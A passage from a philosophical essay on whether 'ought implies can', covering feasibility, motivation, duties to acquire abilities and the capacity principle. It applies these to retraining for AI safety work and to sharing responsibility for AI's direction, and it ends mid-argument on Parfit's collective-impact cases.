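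Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, gives a practical reason for keeping the two tests apart. Suppose some workers are deciding whether to strike for a 20% pay rise or a 10% one. Both are possible, but the larger demand is much more likely to fail. If the workers are very poor, they should probably settle for 10%, but if they are fairly comfortable, the larger demand may be worth the risk. Under a single cut-off, both demands could count as feasible, which would hide how much safer the smaller one is.

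He also describes a psychopath who will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on his first try. The man has a one in 52 chance of succeeding. It sounds wrong to say that he has a duty to draw the jack, but he surely has a duty to pick a card.

Brennan and Southwood can accept this, since picking a card is perfectly feasible even if drawing the right one isn't. But the example limits what we can infer from a low chance of success. The man should try because a wrong card leaves his son no worse off than no card at all. An amateur surgeon usually shouldn't try, because he might kill a patient who could have waited for a real surgeon. If the patient would certainly die otherwise, the surgeon's case looks more like the card case. So when people have a poor chance of preventing a disaster, whether they should try depends a great deal on how much worse a failed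 attempt would make things.

### People who can't bring themselves to act

Feasibility on this account assumes that the person tries, but some people apparently can't try. The philosopher David Estlund thinks this makes no difference to what justice requires of them, except perhaps in clinical cases such as addictions and phobias. On his definition, a person is able to do something if, "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed". In one of his examples, Bill is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish by the road. Bill would succeed if he tried, so he is able to stop, and his selfishness is no defence.

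In *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, Wiens (2015) replies that Estlund's definition is ambiguous. On the reading Wiens finds most plausible, a lack of motivation can make someone unable to act if they have tried in good faith to overcome it. He concludes that justice can't demand what people are too unlikely to be motivated to do. He also criticises Lawford-Smith, who builds trying into her account of feasibility partly because she doesn't want to excuse people from their duties. Wiens points out that this assumes what she needs to show, that obstacles to trying never cancel a duty.

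Gilabert objects instead that doing something intentionally involves deciding to do it, so a person who really can't decide to do it can't do it intentionally. In his example, a spider is about to attack Pedro's helpless friend. Pedro could easily brush the spider aside if he decided to, but his terror of spiders may make him unable to decide. If so, he might do better to call someone else. Gilabert finds Bill's case less convincing because it seems to show only that Bill won't stop dumping rubbish, not that he can't.

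Gilabert seems right about both men, but we still need a way to tell them apart. Stemplowska doubts that good faith can distinguish them. If a good-faith effort is one that feels sincere, people can deceive themselves about how hard they are trying. If it means making certain visible sacrifices, somebody could make them all and still be unwilling.

Stemplowska suggests asking whether any conceivable incentive, even an impossible one such as immortality, would get the person to act. If one would, the person is unwilling rather than unable. Someone about to collapse from exhaustion may not be able to stay awake even to save the whole world, so they count as unable. She makes an exception for people who refuse because they think an act is wrong, since most people would not commit murder for any reward but are still able to.

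The test implies, surprisingly, that Pedro is able to approach the spider to save his friend, however terrified he is, if he would approach it to save his own child. Stemplowska accepts this kind of result because she thinks feasibility should depend only on how difficult an act is, not on how much it burdens the person. Cycling from Oxford to Heathrow with a friend on the back is difficult, though it may be no great sacrifice. Kissing a frog is easy but disgusting.

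This distinction is helpful, but it moves part of the problem from whether a person is able to act to how demanding a duty can be. If a person could face something only for an enormous reward, doing it would be an enormous burden, and that burden may be reason enough to say that she has no duty to do it. Someone who would loathe spending years on mathematics is usually able to study it. If she says "I can't face it", she is making a claim about how much she can be morally required to do, and she would have to defend it as one.

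### People who made themselves unable

Ability also changes with time. In *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, Bassford describes Savanna, who promises at one o'clock to meet her friend Emma for dinner at six. At half past three she goes to the cinema. The film ends at half past five, and the restaurant is an hour's drive away. If duties require present ability, then by half past five Savanna has no duty to be at dinner on time, and she seems to have escaped that duty by doing what she shouldn't have done.

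Bassford proposes that a person has a duty only if she can fulfil it now or could when she first acquired it. Savanna could have kept her promise when she made it, so she still ought to be at the restaurant at six. Bassford argues that a duty of this kind still binds a person unless a weightier duty overrides it or the other person releases her from it, and Emma has not released Savanna.

Brennan and Southwood reject a similar proposal by Frances Howard-Snyder. They imagine a man who slips and breaks his leg as he sets off to meet a friend. It seems natural to say that he no longer has a duty to be there, but the proposal implies that he still does, because he could have left a minute earlier. Bassford can answer that the man has a duty but isn't to blame for breaching it. That is consistent, but it gives up much of the appeal of "ought implies can", which seemed to free people like him from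 the duty as well as the blame.

When a person has caused her own inability, Brennan and Southwood separate what she ought to do from how she ought to feel. Somebody advising Savanna at half past five would scold her and then tell her to ring Emma and apologise. Nobody would advise her to arrive by six. But she ought to feel guilty, even though she can no longer get there. This seems to capture most of what is objectionable about her behaviour without requiring her to do the impossible.

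Bassford's principle also has trouble with people who disabled themselves before the duty began. Margo wants a coffee but doesn't want to pay for it, so she leaves her wallet at home and orders one anyway. She has never been able to pay while owing the money. Bassford says that her duty to pay counts for something, but that paying was never what she ought to do all things considered. This treats her differently from Savanna, which is odd because Margo's behaviour is at least as bad. A simpler explanation is that Margo did wrong by ordering a drink after making sure she couldn't pay for it.

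The man by the pond who kept refusing swimming lessons is more like Margo than Savanna. He has never been able to swim, so "could have" doesn't give him a duty to swim out to the child. If he breached a duty, it must have been an earlier one.

### Duties to become able

Gilabert calls duties to expand one's own abilities "dynamic duties". He developed the idea for theories of justice, where critics often object that an ambitious demand, such as giving everyone equal access to a flourishing life, is unrealistic. Gilabert argues that when people can change the obstacle, they may have a duty to change it so that they can meet the demand later. He offers this as an alternative to lowering the demand or insisting that practicality is irrelevant. He says much the same reasoning applies to morality outside politics.

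A dynamic duty doesn't conflict with "ought implies can", because it requires only steps the person can take. The man by the pond couldn't have rescued anyone in his first summer, but he could have taken a swimming lesson. If he had, he could have taken the next one, and so on until he could swim. In this sense, people are able to do many things next year that they can't do today.

The reason for taking these steps has to come from the harm they might help prevent. The man by the pond clearly had such a reason, since he looked after children near water every summer and the lessons were free. The office worker who was passing had no particular reason to expect that he would ever need to rescue anybody. A dynamic duty also doesn't have to be about one's own skill, since someone who can't learn to swim could ask the council to employ a lifeguard.

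Wiens thinks that dynamic duties do not solve the problem of motivation. Suppose a person ought to give more to charity but doesn't want to, and could become more generous through a series of steps. If he also lacks the motivation to take some of those steps, he may not be able to become more generous, and then he would have no dynamic duty to become so. This is a fair objection to the claim that people can acquire almost any ability given enough time. It is weaker if most people who don't take the steps are merely unwilling, as Stemplowska's test would suggest.

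### Tasks one could finish but won't

Learning a skill takes many separate decisions, and people often don't finish what they start. Holly Smith published the best-known example in 1978, and several philosophers later used versions of it, including Jackson and Pargetter in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes it as follows.

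A student who is about to apply for jobs asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no job. The professor is able to write them, but if she agrees, she will put them off and never do it.

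Possibilists say that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because the actual result of declining would be better than that of agreeing. Both sides can accept that she is able to agree and then write the comments. They disagree about whether that ability settles what she should do now, given that she won't use it.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to agree even if everyone can foresee that the student will then fail to get a job and kill himself. A friend who knew her well would surely advise her to say no. Possibilists reply that good advice can differ from what someone ought to do. Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right,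 we should tell him to turn left, though he ought to turn right.

Actualism, on the other hand, seems to let people off too easily, because the lazier the professor is, the less she has to do. Jackson and Pargetter's version also implies both that she ought to decline and that she ought to agree and write the comments. She can't do both, which is awkward because they object to theories that make it impossible to meet all one's duties. Timmerman and Cohen, who have proposed a view between the two, think that ethicists haven't yet worked out which view is correct.

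One helpful suggestion is that the professor has two kinds of obligation. She ought, without qualification, to agree and write the comments. But given that she won't write them, she ought to decline. Possibilists accept both statements, and she should act on the second if she can't be trusted to write the comments. Declining doesn't excuse her, because she would be doing it because of her own failing.

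It also matters whether the professor can change what she is predicted to do. If she could book an afternoon with the student and write the comments while he waited, agreeing might turn out well, and actualists would have no reason to tell her to decline. Many people who expect to give up on something can make giving up less likely, so their expectation is a poor excuse for not starting if they haven't considered how to do that.

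### Three years of retraining

Suppose a 35-year-old bookkeeper is worried about AI risk. She has no training in machine learning, but she thinks that after three years of study she could do useful AI safety research. She can't do that research now, so if "ought implies can" is true, she has no duty to do it yet. But she can enrol on a course, and no hard constraint stops her finishing it, though whether she has a duty to enrol depends on much else.

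One consideration is her chance of success, which depends on several steps. To invent some figures again, suppose she has a 70% chance of learning enough if she keeps trying. If she does, she has a 40% chance of finding a position where she can use what she learned, and if she finds one, a 50% chance that people with her skills will still be useful by then. Multiplying these gives 14%. If she tends to drop out of courses, the real chance is lower. She shouldn't treat that tendency as a fact about her ability, but it would be foolish to ignore it when she plans.

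The father clearly had a duty to draw a card, though his chance of drawing the jack of hearts was far lower than the bookkeeper's one-in-seven chance of doing the research. But he gave up nothing by drawing, while she would lose three years' pay and perhaps the security of people who depend on her. Singer's more moderate principle does not require her to give up anything morally significant, and three years of her working life are surely significant. His stronger principle might require her to give them up, if a one-in-seven chance of doing the research would prevent enough harm. A mathematics graduate with savings and no dependants would find it harder to object that the sacrifice is too great.

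Her alternatives also matter. If she could do as much good by keeping her job and donating part of her salary, or by doing the accounts for an organisation that works on AI safety, she would have no duty to retrain in particular, though she might still have a duty to do one of the three. If plenty of better-qualified people are applying for the same research posts, retraining would do less good than it seems to.

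*Taking AI Risk Seriously* (Raemon, 2018) reports advice on this choice from Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. When Raemon asked what people who wanted to donate should do, Critch answered roughly that anyone with three years' living costs saved should leave their job, study AI full-time, work out what to do, and do it. He thought the field lacked people who understood both the technical work and the politics between organisations. He had more urgent projects than he could finish and few people he could hand them to, so he thought the field most needed more people to spend long enough learning how to help.

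The advice has qualifications that make it less drastic. The savings had to be enough to live on comfortably, and were meant to prevent worry about money rather than to pay for three years of study. The study itself might take between six months and two years. The advice was for people who could already direct their own studies and weren't busy with something comparably important. They didn't all need to become researchers; the aim was to understand AI development well enough to make informed decisions, whatever work they did. Many people in the bookkeeper's position would not meet these conditions. The advice is also the opinion of one person in the field, recorded by someone who didn't endorse all of it.

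Raemon was largely persuaded but wrote "I still don't see any of this as an obligation", and described it instead as obviously the right thing for people like Raemon to do. It is not entirely clear how something could be obviously right for a person to do without being a duty, but Raemon may have meant that it was the best option and that morality doesn't always require the best.

But the post also suggests a more practical reason. Raemon took five years to become able to think seriously about the subject, and found it very important to do this without pressure or a sense of obligation in the first few years. Raemon had also spent three increasingly miserable years believing that the world was burning, and had seen others do the same. This is good evidence that some people shouldn't dwell on such a duty, but weaker evidence that they don't have one, since a person can have a duty even if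 she would act better without dwelling on it.

The consideration that has probably changed most since 2018 is whether a skill will still matter once someone has learned it. Raemon then thought AI as capable as people was plausible within ten years, quite possible within twenty and quite likely within thirty, but admitted taking many of these numbers from what respected acquaintances seemed to think. On those estimates, someone who studied for three years could expect several more years to use what they had learned, but eight of the first ten years have now passed.

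Some forecasters expect AI systems to be able to do most AI research without human direction within a few years, while others think this is decades away. If it happens within a few years, the bookkeeper might qualify just as people are no longer needed for the work she trained for, and she would have done better to help in a way she already could. If it is decades away, three years of retraining is a small part of the time available, and the main questions are again her chances and how much she would have to give up. Because she can't tell which forecasts are right, an argument for retraining is weaker if it works only on the slower ones.

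Automated research wouldn't necessarily make the bookkeeper's training worthless. Someone would have to decide which problems the systems should work on and judge whether their results were sound, at least until people had good reason to trust the systems. That could make some human skills more valuable, but it would help her less if checking the results took more experience than a newcomer could get in three years. The broader understanding that Critch recommended may be a safer choice than a narrow technical skill, because she could use it in several kinds of work and would have some of it within months.

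All this makes it hard to believe that an ordinary person with no relevant background has a duty to spend three years retraining. A duty to find out whether she should is easier to defend. Critch suggested spending half an hour working out whether it would be useful to spend four hours on a problem, and Raemon recommended thinking about AI for three hours before spending a weekend on it. The bookkeeper could take an introductory evening course before resigning. If she hated it or made no progress, she would have lost very little, and if it went well, she would have a much better idea of what she could do.

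## Whether greater ability brings a greater duty

A mathematics graduate could probably learn to do useful AI safety research sooner than the bookkeeper could, and someone already working in the field could do some tomorrow. It is much easier to defend the idea that the more able person should act first than that she should sacrifice more, though it is natural to think that the more a person can do about a harm, the stronger their duty to do it.

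### Effectiveness and cost

The philosopher David Miller discussed the capacity principle in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), a paper about what he called remedial responsibility. A person is remedially responsible for a bad situation if they have a special obligation to put it right that other people do not share equally. Under the capacity principle, this responsibility depends on how able each person is to put the situation right, so if a child is drowning off a beach, the strongest swimmer there should go in.

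Miller objected that the principle "seems to blend together two different factors", how effective a helper would be and how great a burden helping would place on them. Ballivian's *The Capacity to Aid* quotes his example, in which the strongest swimmer may be frightened or may dislike the attention that follows a successful rescue. If she is only slightly stronger than the next swimmer but would suffer much more, it isn't obvious that she should go. Miller concluded that we must weigh effectiveness against burden to tell whose capacity is greatest in the morally relevant sense.

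Some invented figures show how much depends on the way we weigh a rescuer's distress against the child's chance of being saved. Suppose there is time for only one attempt. Ana is the best swimmer and has a 90% chance of saving the child, but she is terrified of the sea and would suffer eight hours of serious distress. Ben has an 80% chance and would suffer three hours. Cal can't swim, but he could throw a lifebelt from the rocks with a 60% chance of success and no distress. We can score each person by taking their chance of success in percentage points and subtracting their hours of distress times a weight. The weight is the number of percentage points of the child's chance we would give up to spare a rescuer one hour of distress.

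| Weight on an hour of distress | Ana | Ben | Cal | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 60 | Ana |
| 1 | 82 | 77 | 60 | Ana |
| 3 | 66 | 71 | 60 | Ben |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 | Cal |

Ben overtakes Ana when the weight rises above 2, and Cal overtakes Ben at about 6.7. But with a weight of 10, we would let the child's risk of death rise by ten percentage points to spare somebody an hour of fear, which is absurd. Even a weight of 1 seems too high, so Ana should go. When a life is at stake and the costs are only unpleasant, Miller's problem is less serious than it first looks. If the child had just dropped a hat in the water, Ana's fear would be a good reason to let Ben fetch it.

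The burden on the rescuer matters more when the rescuer could die. Suppose instead that Ana has a weak heart and a 12% chance of dying in the attempt, while Ben has a 1% chance. If we count both lives equally, sending Ana saves 0.78 lives on average (0.90 minus 0.12) and sending Ben saves 0.79 (0.80 minus 0.01). Ben should go, though he is less likely to succeed. Most people would also let Ana count her own life for more than a stranger's, which strengthens the case for sending Ben.

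Ballivian thinks the capacity principle should not take into account the burden on the rescuer. On this view, fear reduces a swimmer's capacity only if it makes her less likely to succeed, for instance because she might freeze in the water. The post compares two people with the same chance of saving a child, one in work clothes that the rescue would ruin and the other in a swimsuit. Ballivian's intuition is that both have the same capacity and equally strong obligations.

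A greater burden doesn't seem to reduce a person's capacity to help. Ruined clothes don't make anyone a worse swimmer, just as disgust doesn't make Stemplowska's frog any harder to kiss. But if one rescuer is enough, the person in the swimsuit should surely go. Perhaps both people have an equally strong duty to make sure that somebody saves the child, and the one with the lighter burden should swim. If so, Stemplowska and Miller disagree mostly about the word "capacity", since both have to consider the rescuer's burden at some point.

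Ballivian suggests that the strength of an obligation is proportional to capacity, which is harder to accept. Suppose Ana and Ben have gone home and only Cal is left. His chance of saving the child is two-thirds of Ana's, but his duty to throw the lifebelt doesn't seem to be two-thirds as strong as hers would have been, and it would be just as shocking if he walked away. Ana's greater ability was a reason for her, rather than Cal, to act, but it is much less clear that it made her duty stronger.

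### Causation, fault, benefit and community

Ability is only one reason for assigning a duty to a particular person. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins lists four others from Miller's work. The person may have caused the harm, perhaps innocently. They may be at fault for it or have benefited from it. Or they may belong to the same community as the victim, such as a family or a nation.

Collins adapts one of Miller's examples, in which an injured mountaineer needs someone to help him down. If the injury is serious, perhaps the strongest member of the team should go, in case he needs carrying. If it is minor, his closest friend may be the right person, and if somebody caused the injury, perhaps she should go to make up for it. If the climber's sister caused the accident and is the strongest member of the team, then her strength, her relationship to him and her role in the accident all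 count towards her duty, though her strength counts for less if she is only slightly stronger than the others.

Collins suggests that the burden of helping may weaken some grounds for a duty more than others. If helping would be very burdensome, the sister's strength might no longer be much of a reason for her to go, but her fault in causing the accident might still be one. This seems plausible, because we expect people to go to much more trouble over harms they have wrongly caused than over harms they merely happen to be good at preventing.

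When a group has the duty, Collins proposes dividing the costs in two steps. Suppose five teenagers are moving a bookcase when Tim, who is chatting and not watching his feet, stumbles and lets it fall on a passing child's foot. Everyone should lift it off at once, as hard as they can, but the medical bill should be divided according to fault and capacity. If the bill is £900 and fault matters twice as much as capacity, fault accounts for £600, all of which Tim should pay because only he was careless. Capacity accounts for the other £300. If all five can afford the same amount, each pays £60 of that, so Tim pays £660 in total.

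It is hard to say how the grounds of responsibility should be weighted, though the arithmetic is easy once the weights are chosen. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, notes that Miller thought no ground always outweighs the others and that "there is no algorithm" for settling disputes between them. We have to rely on intuition, which lets people favour whichever ground gives them the least responsibility.

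In an earlier article, *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objected that Miller's theory can let states that caused suffering elsewhere avoid having to relieve it. This would be a serious fault if one party had to bear all the responsibility, but the bookcase example suggests that responsibility can be divided. Whoever can lift the bookcase should lift it, and the person who dropped it can still owe the money afterwards.

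Capacity also has a practical advantage. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, points out that it is nearly impossible to tell how much any one rich person has contributed to global poverty or gained from its causes, but it may be much easier to see what that person could do about it now. Iwaki adds that knowing what each person can do doesn't get people to coordinate.

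In his lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) defended equal sacrifice, rather than capacity, as the main principle for climate change. He starts by considering ability, exempting societies that have endemic poverty and could not lift their members out of it. The rest, he argues, should cut emissions until each has given up the same amount of economic growth per person.

Suppose two of these countries each give up $200 per person, which cuts emissions by four tonnes per person in the first and one tonne in the second. The first country does four times as much good but gives up no more than the second. Under equal sacrifice, a country with greater ability should therefore achieve more, but it does not have to give up more. The same idea is also useful for individuals with rare talents.

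### What rescue laws require

Some countries make it a crime not to help in an emergency, but limit this duty according to what a person is able to do and the risk or burden of doing it. Article 223-6 of the French Criminal Code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger when they could have done so, either by acting themselves or by calling for help, without risk to themselves or others. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code, which covers accidents and other emergencies, punishes people who fail to give necessary help that can reasonably be expected of them, in particular when they could give it without considerable danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties.

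Both laws make ability a condition of the duty, but they differ in what excuses a person from helping. The French wording excuses anyone who would have to take a risk. Under the German wording, danger is an excuse only if it is considerable, so the law could require someone to take a small risk, but it also excuses people who have something else important to do. Rath's German teaching notes, *Besonderer Teil III*, give the examples of a drowning person in water full of crocodiles and a passer-by who has to get his own small child to an emergency doctor. A driver who caused an accident can't refuse to help on the ground that staying might lead to his own prosecution.

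Another set of notes, *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt* from the Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht, states that the duty applies to every citizen who can perform the required act. The offence is failing to act, whatever the result. Somebody who throws a lifebelt and misses has therefore fulfilled the duty, much as the father in Gilabert's example has fulfilled his once he draws a card.

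Someone who can't help in the obvious way may still have a duty to help in another. In a case reported in the criminal law journal HRRS, a man did nothing while another person violently attacked a victim in a flat. The trial court accepted that he was in too poor a physical state to take on the attacker, but convicted him because he could have gone out and called the neighbours, or got them to ring the police. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that the conviction could not stand because the trial court had not properly considered whether help was necessary and whether he was able to give it. So the trial court was right to look for something else the man could have done, but it also had to show that this would have been real help.

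According to an East German commentary, the *Kommentar Strafgesetzbuch* (1981), people had no duty to help if someone else was already giving enough help, unless they could help more effectively. Its examples are a doctor and someone with a vehicle that could take the victim away. If several people were equally able to help, none of them could rely on the others to do it.

This last rule avoids a problem that arises when people share liability. Dillbary, a legal scholar, gives the example of four bystanders, any of whom could prevent an expected harm of $100 by spending $60. If they would split the damages equally, each expects to pay $25 for doing nothing, so all four would rather keep their $60. A duty that falls in full on each bystander, or on the one best placed to help, doesn't have this effect.

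These laws give the capacity principle some support. A doctor at the roadside may have to do more than other people because she can help more, and she may have to stay when they can leave. But nothing in the laws' wording requires her to accept more danger than anyone else because she is skilled. The laws are also only modest evidence about morality. Legislators have good reasons not to punish every moral failing, and English law has no general duty to rescue strangers. The laws also concern emergencies that are usually over within hours, so they offer little guidance on the duties of someone whose skill would be useful for forty years.

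### The objection from talent

Many people think it unfair to give someone a greater duty because they are good at something. The doctor at the roadside loses only an hour, which is little to ask. But a gifted mathematician who wants to work on number theory might have to give up that career because she could do more good by making AI systems safer, while her less gifted classmates remain free to choose their work.

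Ronald Dworkin raised a related problem in his 1981 work on economic equality. He imagined shipwrecked people who divide an island's resources by auction. If they also auctioned one another's labour, they would bid most for the time of the most talented. A talented person who wanted leisure would have to outbid everyone else for her own time, and she could probably afford that only by working at whatever paid her best. Philosophers call this "the slavery of the talented". Dworkin concluded that talents shouldn't be auctioned along with the island's resources.

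G. A. Cohen discussed a milder case in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). A woman could be a doctor or a gardener. People need her far more as a doctor, but she would rather garden at equal pay and will practise medicine only for much more money. Cohen thought that nobody should force her, but that if she believed in equality, she should choose to be a doctor at ordinary pay. Such a duty isn't slavery, because she can refuse it without punishment. He also thought that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, and that if medicine made her miserable, higher pay would only compensate her for that.

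Cohen seems right that a moral duty differs from a system of forced labour. Lucas Stanczyk goes further, arguing that a just state may sometimes limit the occupational freedom of people such as doctors when others would otherwise go without basic care. But pointing out that the mathematician is legally free doesn't answer her complaint, which is that people will think she has done wrong if she spends her life on number theory, when they wouldn't think so if she were less able.

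A better answer separates what people give up from what they achieve, as Miller does with countries. Suppose everyone has a duty to spend a tenth of their working time on preventing serious harm. The mathematician spends hers looking for faults in AI systems, and her classmate spends his doing a charity's accounts. She may prevent far more harm than he does, and it would be wrong for her to spend those hours on something she did badly. But she gives up no more than he does, so she can't say that her talent has required any extra sacrifice.

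But any fixed share looks arbitrary when the difference in ability is large enough. If a doctor has worked her tenth and could save another hundred lives by staying one more hour, she clearly ought to stay. That may be because of the hundred lives rather than her skill, since a clerk who could save as many by staying an hour at his desk ought to stay too. But doctors will be in this position more often than clerks, because skill gives people more opportunities to prevent serious harm with little sacrifice. Skilled people may therefore have to do more, even if skill itself is not a reason to demand more of them.

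After each extra hour there will be another patient, and Singer's strong principle would require the doctor to keep working until stopping did as much good as going on. Another Miller, Richard W. Miller (2004), proposed a less demanding principle in *Beneficence, duty and distance*. Roughly, people have to care about others' needs only up to the point where caring more would put them at significant risk of a worse life. This allows some luxuries. Slater, in *Miller's tale*, thinks the principle is inadequate but sees an advantage in it, because it governs people's general disposition to help instead of applying afresh to every opportunity, so the demands don't pile up.

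One worry is that the principle may place the weakest duties on people who would sacrifice the most by changing their plans. If a year away from number theory would ruin the mathematician's life, she may have no duty to take one, while an equally talented but more easygoing person would have that duty. This is a little like excusing Professor Procrastinate because she is lazy, although loving a subject, unlike laziness, is hardly a failing.

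It also matters whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require. Sarah Stroud distinguishes this view from the view that how much morality can require depends on the reason for the sacrifice. The second view seems more plausible. Giving up a career would be far too much to require for slightly better spam filters, but it might not be if doing so were very likely to prevent thousands of deaths. Few people can be that confident about what their careers will achieve, so the mathematician has a much better case than she would if the benefits were certain.

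Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, connects these questions with "ought implies can". He thinks the principle answers a practical question, whether it would be fair or sensible to demand what someone can't do, and doesn't follow from the meaning of "ought". That question is the extreme case of a wider one, how much we may reasonably demand of people. If Kühler is right, "I can't" and "it would be too great a sacrifice" are the same kind of plea and differ mainly in strength. Vranas would disagree, since he thinks the principle is a conceptual truth. But Kühler's view fits how people argue about hard cases. It is often unclear whether the frightened swimmer can't go in or would merely suffer terribly if she did, and on his view we may not need to decide.

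### Sharing responsibility for the direction of AI

In 2022, Erik Persson and Maria Hedlund asked how citizens, consumers, companies and governments should share forward-looking responsibility for guiding AI in a beneficial, safe and democratic direction. For example, should consumers avoid applications that sell their data to questionable businesses, and should citizens protest if the police use biased systems? Persson and Hedlund didn't try to answer such specific questions. They took five principles from debates about climate change (effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability) and worked out what each would imply for AI.

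Assigning responsibility by effectiveness usually means assigning it by ability, because the people who can do most are usually the most effective. Large companies, international organisations and the governments of rich countries should therefore have more responsibility than most individuals, and some individuals should have much more than others. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether it would be more effective to exclude individuals altogether. They also point out that a division of responsibility won't work if the people affected think it grossly unfair, even if it looks efficient.

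Equality could mean that everyone has the same responsibility. Persson and Hedlund think this isn't possible while knowledge, power and money are so unequal, so anyone who wants it has to reduce those inequalities first. Equality could also mean sharing responsibility in the way that spreads the risks and benefits of AI most equally. Experts would then have an important part, since someone has to know how to do this. But Persson and Hedlund expect that involving more groups in decisions would also help, because those groups would raise concerns that others might miss.

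Desert normally depends on what people have already done. Persson and Hedlund adapt it by asking who is now creating risks or possible benefits. That gives more responsibility to companies, governments and individuals who work on AI. These are mostly the people with the greatest ability to change its direction, but here their responsibility comes from their part in creating the risks or benefits. An engineer building a risky system should do something about the risk because she is partly responsible for it, even if someone else could fix it better.

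Persson and Hedlund use "need" to mean vulnerability to the effects of AI. In climate debates, people often argue that the poorest countries should bear less of the burden. Persson and Hedlund doubt that this argument applies to AI, because people with less responsibility may also have less influence. If the aim is to protect the most vulnerable, able people should do much of the work, but the vulnerable should also have a say in it.

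Ability therefore matters under every principle, either because it makes help more effective or because it limits what people can take on. Persson and Hedlund count money, political influence and knowledge as ability, including knowledge of subjects such as ethics and development studies as well as of the technology. They accept "ought implies can" and describe it as almost universally accepted, which is more accurate for philosophers than for the people in Buckwalter and Turri's experiments. It seems to follow that people with little knowledge, money or power can't have much responsibility for AI.

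They resist this conclusion by pointing out that ability can change. If there is an independent reason, such as equality, for a person or group to have more responsibility, they may have a duty to become more able, and everyone else may have a duty to help them. This goes further than Gilabert's dynamic duties seem to at first, because much of the cost could fall on others. If there were good reasons to involve people like the bookkeeper in AI safety, a government or a rich donor might have a duty to pay for her course, and she would have less reason to complain about three years without a salary.

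But the argument depends on there being an independent reason to learn about AI. People whom AI is likely to harm have a clear reason to understand it well enough to object. A town needs some lifeguards but doesn't need to train every resident as one, and it is similarly less clear that everyone should learn about AI, since learning takes time they could spend on other problems.

Persson and Hedlund also consider the converse of "ought implies can", which is "can implies ought". This is obviously false as a general rule, since people can do all sorts of terrible and pointless things. Persson and Hedlund suggest that it makes some sense when everyone already agrees that something should be done and the only question is who should do it. In that case, anyone who can help should help to the extent of their ability. They add that the importance of the task has to be balanced against the burden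 on the individual, so that the most able people don't bear an unreasonable share.

With that qualification, the claim is close to Singer's principle. The assumption of agreement is more doubtful. Nearly everyone wants AI to be beneficial and safe, but they can still disagree about whether a particular company should slow down or whether a particular law would help. Persson and Hedlund acknowledge that the goal is very abstract and that responsibilities may need more specific goals. If someone wrongly believes that a direction for AI development is safe, her ability to push development that way does not give her a duty to do so.

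They also have a reply to the objection from talent. The objection depends on responsibility being a burden, but they point out that it can also be an honour and that it brings influence. This is some comfort to a person who wants to shape AI, but the complaint comes from the mathematician who would rather be left to work on number theory, and the reply does little for her.

The reply relies on a link between responsibility and influence that Persson and Hedlund make throughout the paper. They argue that it makes little sense to tell someone that she is responsible for a matter but has no say in it. For example, it would be irrational for an organisation's annual meeting to make the board responsible for the finances but forbid it to make financial decisions. They infer that giving more responsibility to underrepresented or vulnerable groups would put pressure on everyone else to give those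 groups more influence.

The example works because the meeting that assigns the responsibility can also grant the power. Nobody has such authority over AI development as a whole. If philosophers decide that warehouse workers are responsible for the direction of AI, companies still don't have to listen to the workers. And if the workers have no influence, "ought implies can" suggests that they don't yet have the responsibility either. It may be better to argue that they should have a say because AI will affect their lives, and to consider their duties once they have that say.

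The link between ability and duty is more worrying when it applies to the most able people. Those with the most knowledge, money and power already have the most influence over AI, and Persson and Hedlund warn that giving them responsibility because they are able could give them still more. Suppose a company claims that only its own engineers understand its systems well enough to judge whether they are safe. If that is true, the engineers have a strong duty to judge carefully, but it doesn't follow that regulators should let the company decide whether to release the systems. The engineers can have a duty to test the systems and report honestly what they find while somebody else has the authority to make that decision.

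## When one person's effect is small, shared or uncertain

An engineer who finds a serious fault in an AI system may change nothing, because her employer may release the system anyway. Most people who want to influence AI development have much less control than she does, since anything they achieve depends on what thousands of others do. If one person's actions make no difference to whether a harm happens, she seems unable to prevent it. "Ought implies can" would then free her from any duty to do so.

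The usual test case comes from Derek Parfit. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes it as follows. Ten thousand men are in a desert, suffering from intense thirst. Ten thousand people near the desert each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. If most of them give their pints, they will relieve the men's suffering. But one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, no more than a drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel.

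Each person can pour in her pint, but she may be unable to relieve anyone's thirst by doing so. On Brennan and Southwood's test, relieving the men is feasible for the ten thousand together, because they would very probably succeed if they all tried, but it is not feasible for any one of them. So if each person has a duty, it is a duty to pour, much as the father in Gilabert's example has a duty to draw a card. The father's duty is easy to explain because his card might be the jack of hearts, but it is harder to say what a single pint might do.

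### Small effects on many people

Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore effects because they are small. Suppose a pint of water is shared among 10,000 thirsty men, and relieves each of them by a ten-thousandth as much as a full pint would. In total it gives as much relief as one man would get from drinking the whole pint, so it is well worth giving up some water to provide it.

But a single drop may not give any relief at all. Thirst matters here because of how it feels, and by assumption no man feels any better for one more drop. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore acts with imperceptible effects on many people, but finds his main arguments for this highly questionable. One of them is that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, raises a similar doubt by adapting another of Parfit's cases,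 in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. One switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel, though all thousand together cause agony. Kagan finds it hard to believe that a pain could be worse without feeling worse.

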